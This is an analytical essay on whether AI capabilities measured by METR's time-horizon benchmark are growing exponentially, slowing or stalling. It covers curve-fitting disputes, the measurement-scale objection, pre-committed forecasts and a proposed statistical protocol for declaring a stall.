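In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon results up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. The S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, but they measured errors in horizon length rather than in doublings, so the few models with the longest horizons dominated the comparison. They presented the curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and said that the data alone couldn't rule out either shape.

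Later models have ruled out that curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and METR put GPT-5, released two months after that point, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling was probably below five hours. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, although the bottom of its interval was close to five. Claude Mythos Preview's score of at least 16 hours leaves much less room for doubt. The fact that every exponential must end at some point is a poor reason to think this one is ending now. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the episode with official energy forecasts that predicted, year after year, that solar power's growth would level off.

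Ge and colleagues' second model explains why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. It treats an AI system's ability as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. As one levels off, the other is still rising steeply, so the combined curve keeps climbing until no new advance takes over. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. If that is right, any slowdown began only in mid-2026, and a few months of results can't confirm or refute it. Evidence about causes, such as the growth of computing power, is more useful than another curve fitted to the same data.

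### The objection that capability has no units

All of these tests assume that a step on the scale means the same amount of progress everywhere. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Temperature does, since the step from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as the step from 2°C to 3°C. But in a maths test marked out of 10, the step from 4 to 6 may not equal the step from 6 to 8, so the scores show who did better but not by how much.

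Lewis argues that METR's horizon has the same problem, even though hours are real units, because hours measure the tasks and not the agent's ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, the gain between these two versions would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks a model passes. The same progress looks exponential in hours and roughly linear in tasks passed, and nothing in the data shows which measure better reflects ability.

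Lewis also suspects that the acceleration of 2024 is partly an artefact. If ability rises steadily, but each unit of ability adds two points on an easy test and four on a harder one, progress will seem to double in speed when models move to the harder test. Something similar may have happened in METR's suite, where models moved around 2024 from very short software tasks to longer ones that separate strong from weak models more sharply. Many of the ECI's benchmarks also date from 2024 or later, and on average these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Two of Epoch AI's measures could therefore agree because they share a flaw. Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", but it fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI.

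The same effect could create a false slowdown. Human graders often disagree, so open-ended tasks may separate models less sharply than tasks with automatic tests. As evaluators add more open-ended tasks, steady progress would look slower.

This objection is much weaker against the claim that progress has stopped than against the claim that it has slowed. If an agent's ability hasn't changed, it hasn't changed on any scale that ranks agents correctly. But a doubling time that goes from four months to eight could be a slowdown on one scale and steady progress on another. The objection is also weaker when the gaps being compared are very unequal. Lewis accepts that people can often tell a large difference from a small one. For example, the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. He recommends replacing questions about capability in general with specific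 ones, and considers economic measures the least bad summary. In software, a specific question might be whether an agent can run a shop's payment system for three months without a serious fault, and what that would cost.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

A specific forecast, such as a 167-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by a certain date, can be checked without settling what capability really is. Writing it down beforehand also prevents anyone from picking a trend afterward to fit the result.

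The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, reported median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026. Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, was already four hours. The difference is well within the measurement error. But if the horizon then doubled every four months, it would reach about 15 hours by the end of the year, more than two doublings above the forecasts. A result of 12 hours or more would suggest that the forecasts were far too low. A result near four hours would count against extrapolating the trend, but would be too noisy to refute it alone. Either result would have to come from the task suite the forecasters had in mind, because METR has since changed its tasks.

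The differences between forecasts of the 50% horizon are more useful. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four curves that matched METR's results equally well and calculated when each would reach one month of human work, or 167 hours. The first row of the table is METR's older extrapolation, based on a doubling time of six to seven months.

| Forecast | One-month horizon | Result that would embarrass it |
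|---|---|---|
| METR's older trend | 2030 | Reached by early 2028 |
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | Not reached by mid-2029 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | Not reached by late 2028 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | Not reached by early 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Reached at any time |

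Moss warns that these ranges are too narrow because the calculation treats METR's human times as exact. A result that misses a date by two or three months is therefore weak evidence of a stall.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts when an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a company's programmers, will arrive. METR pointed out that this date can move anywhere between 2028 and 2050 depending on a single number in the project's model, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. A forecast with that range is almost impossible to prove wrong unless the project also commits to a value for that number.

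A rough calculation shows how much that number matters and how soon it could be tested. It takes the horizon from 16 hours to 125 years of human work, a threshold Moss uses for the Automated Coder, with a first doubling that takes four months. The horizon reaches that threshold in 4.6 years if every doubling takes four months, and in 2.6 years if each takes 10% less time than the one before. After one year, the two paths differ by only 0.4 doublings, far too little to measure. After two years, they are at 6 and 8.7 doublings, a gap that even two measurements as noisy as Opus 4.6's could just about detect. Six doublings by then would count against the early dates that depend on rapid acceleration, while eight or nine would count against forecasts that assume a steady pace.

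### A protocol for declaring a stall

Evaluators could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a test before they see any results. A workable version for one capability, such as fixing faults without breaking anything else, might look like this:

1. Write a private set of tasks, check them for errors, and have skilled people complete them. Keep a second private set in reserve.
2. Give every model the same harness and the same budget. METR found no significant difference when it tried Claude Code and Codex in place of its own harness, but that may not hold for later models, so the newest model should also get a second run with its maker's harness and twice the budget.
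3. Record the share of tasks completed at 95% reliability as well as at 50%.
4. Test at least three generations of models from at least three companies over at least a year, and rerun the oldest model alongside the newest.
5. Publish the rule for declaring a stall, and the date of the decision, before testing begins.

The 95% threshold is a compromise, because 99% is much harder to measure. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length. Even 300 error-free tasks would be too few to compare models. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 98% to 99%, each model would need to attempt about 2,300 tasks, compared with about 430 for an improvement from 90% to 95%. At the $50 an hour that Lee reports as METR's minimum pay,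 having three people attempt each of 430 one-hour tasks would cost about $65,000, roughly the same as having one person attempt eight 160-hour tasks.

Evaluators should declare a stall only if they have evidence that any improvement was small. It isn't enough that the newest model is not significantly better, because a small, noisy test can easily miss a real improvement. For time horizons, they could declare a stall if the top of the 95% interval for a year's gain was below one doubling, when the trend predicts 3.3. The equivalent for tasks of a fixed length is evidence that the failure rate has not halved. If the interval included both no gain and the full trend, the test would be too weak to decide.

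If two identical scores had errors as large as those for Opus 4.6, and the errors were uncorrelated, the interval for the difference between the scores would run from −2.6 to +2.6 doublings. That is so wide that this rule could hardly ever identify a stall after one year. With a correlation of 0.9, the interval would run from −0.8 to +0.8 doublings, which is narrow enough for the rule to identify a stall.

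An apparent stall in one test is weak evidence if evaluators are running many tests. If six capabilities are all improving and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one capability will seem to have stalled 26% of the time. Evaluators should retest any apparent stall on the reserve tasks. They should also inspect the failures and check that skilled people still pass the tasks. Finally, they should check whether the larger budget or the maker's harness restores the trend.
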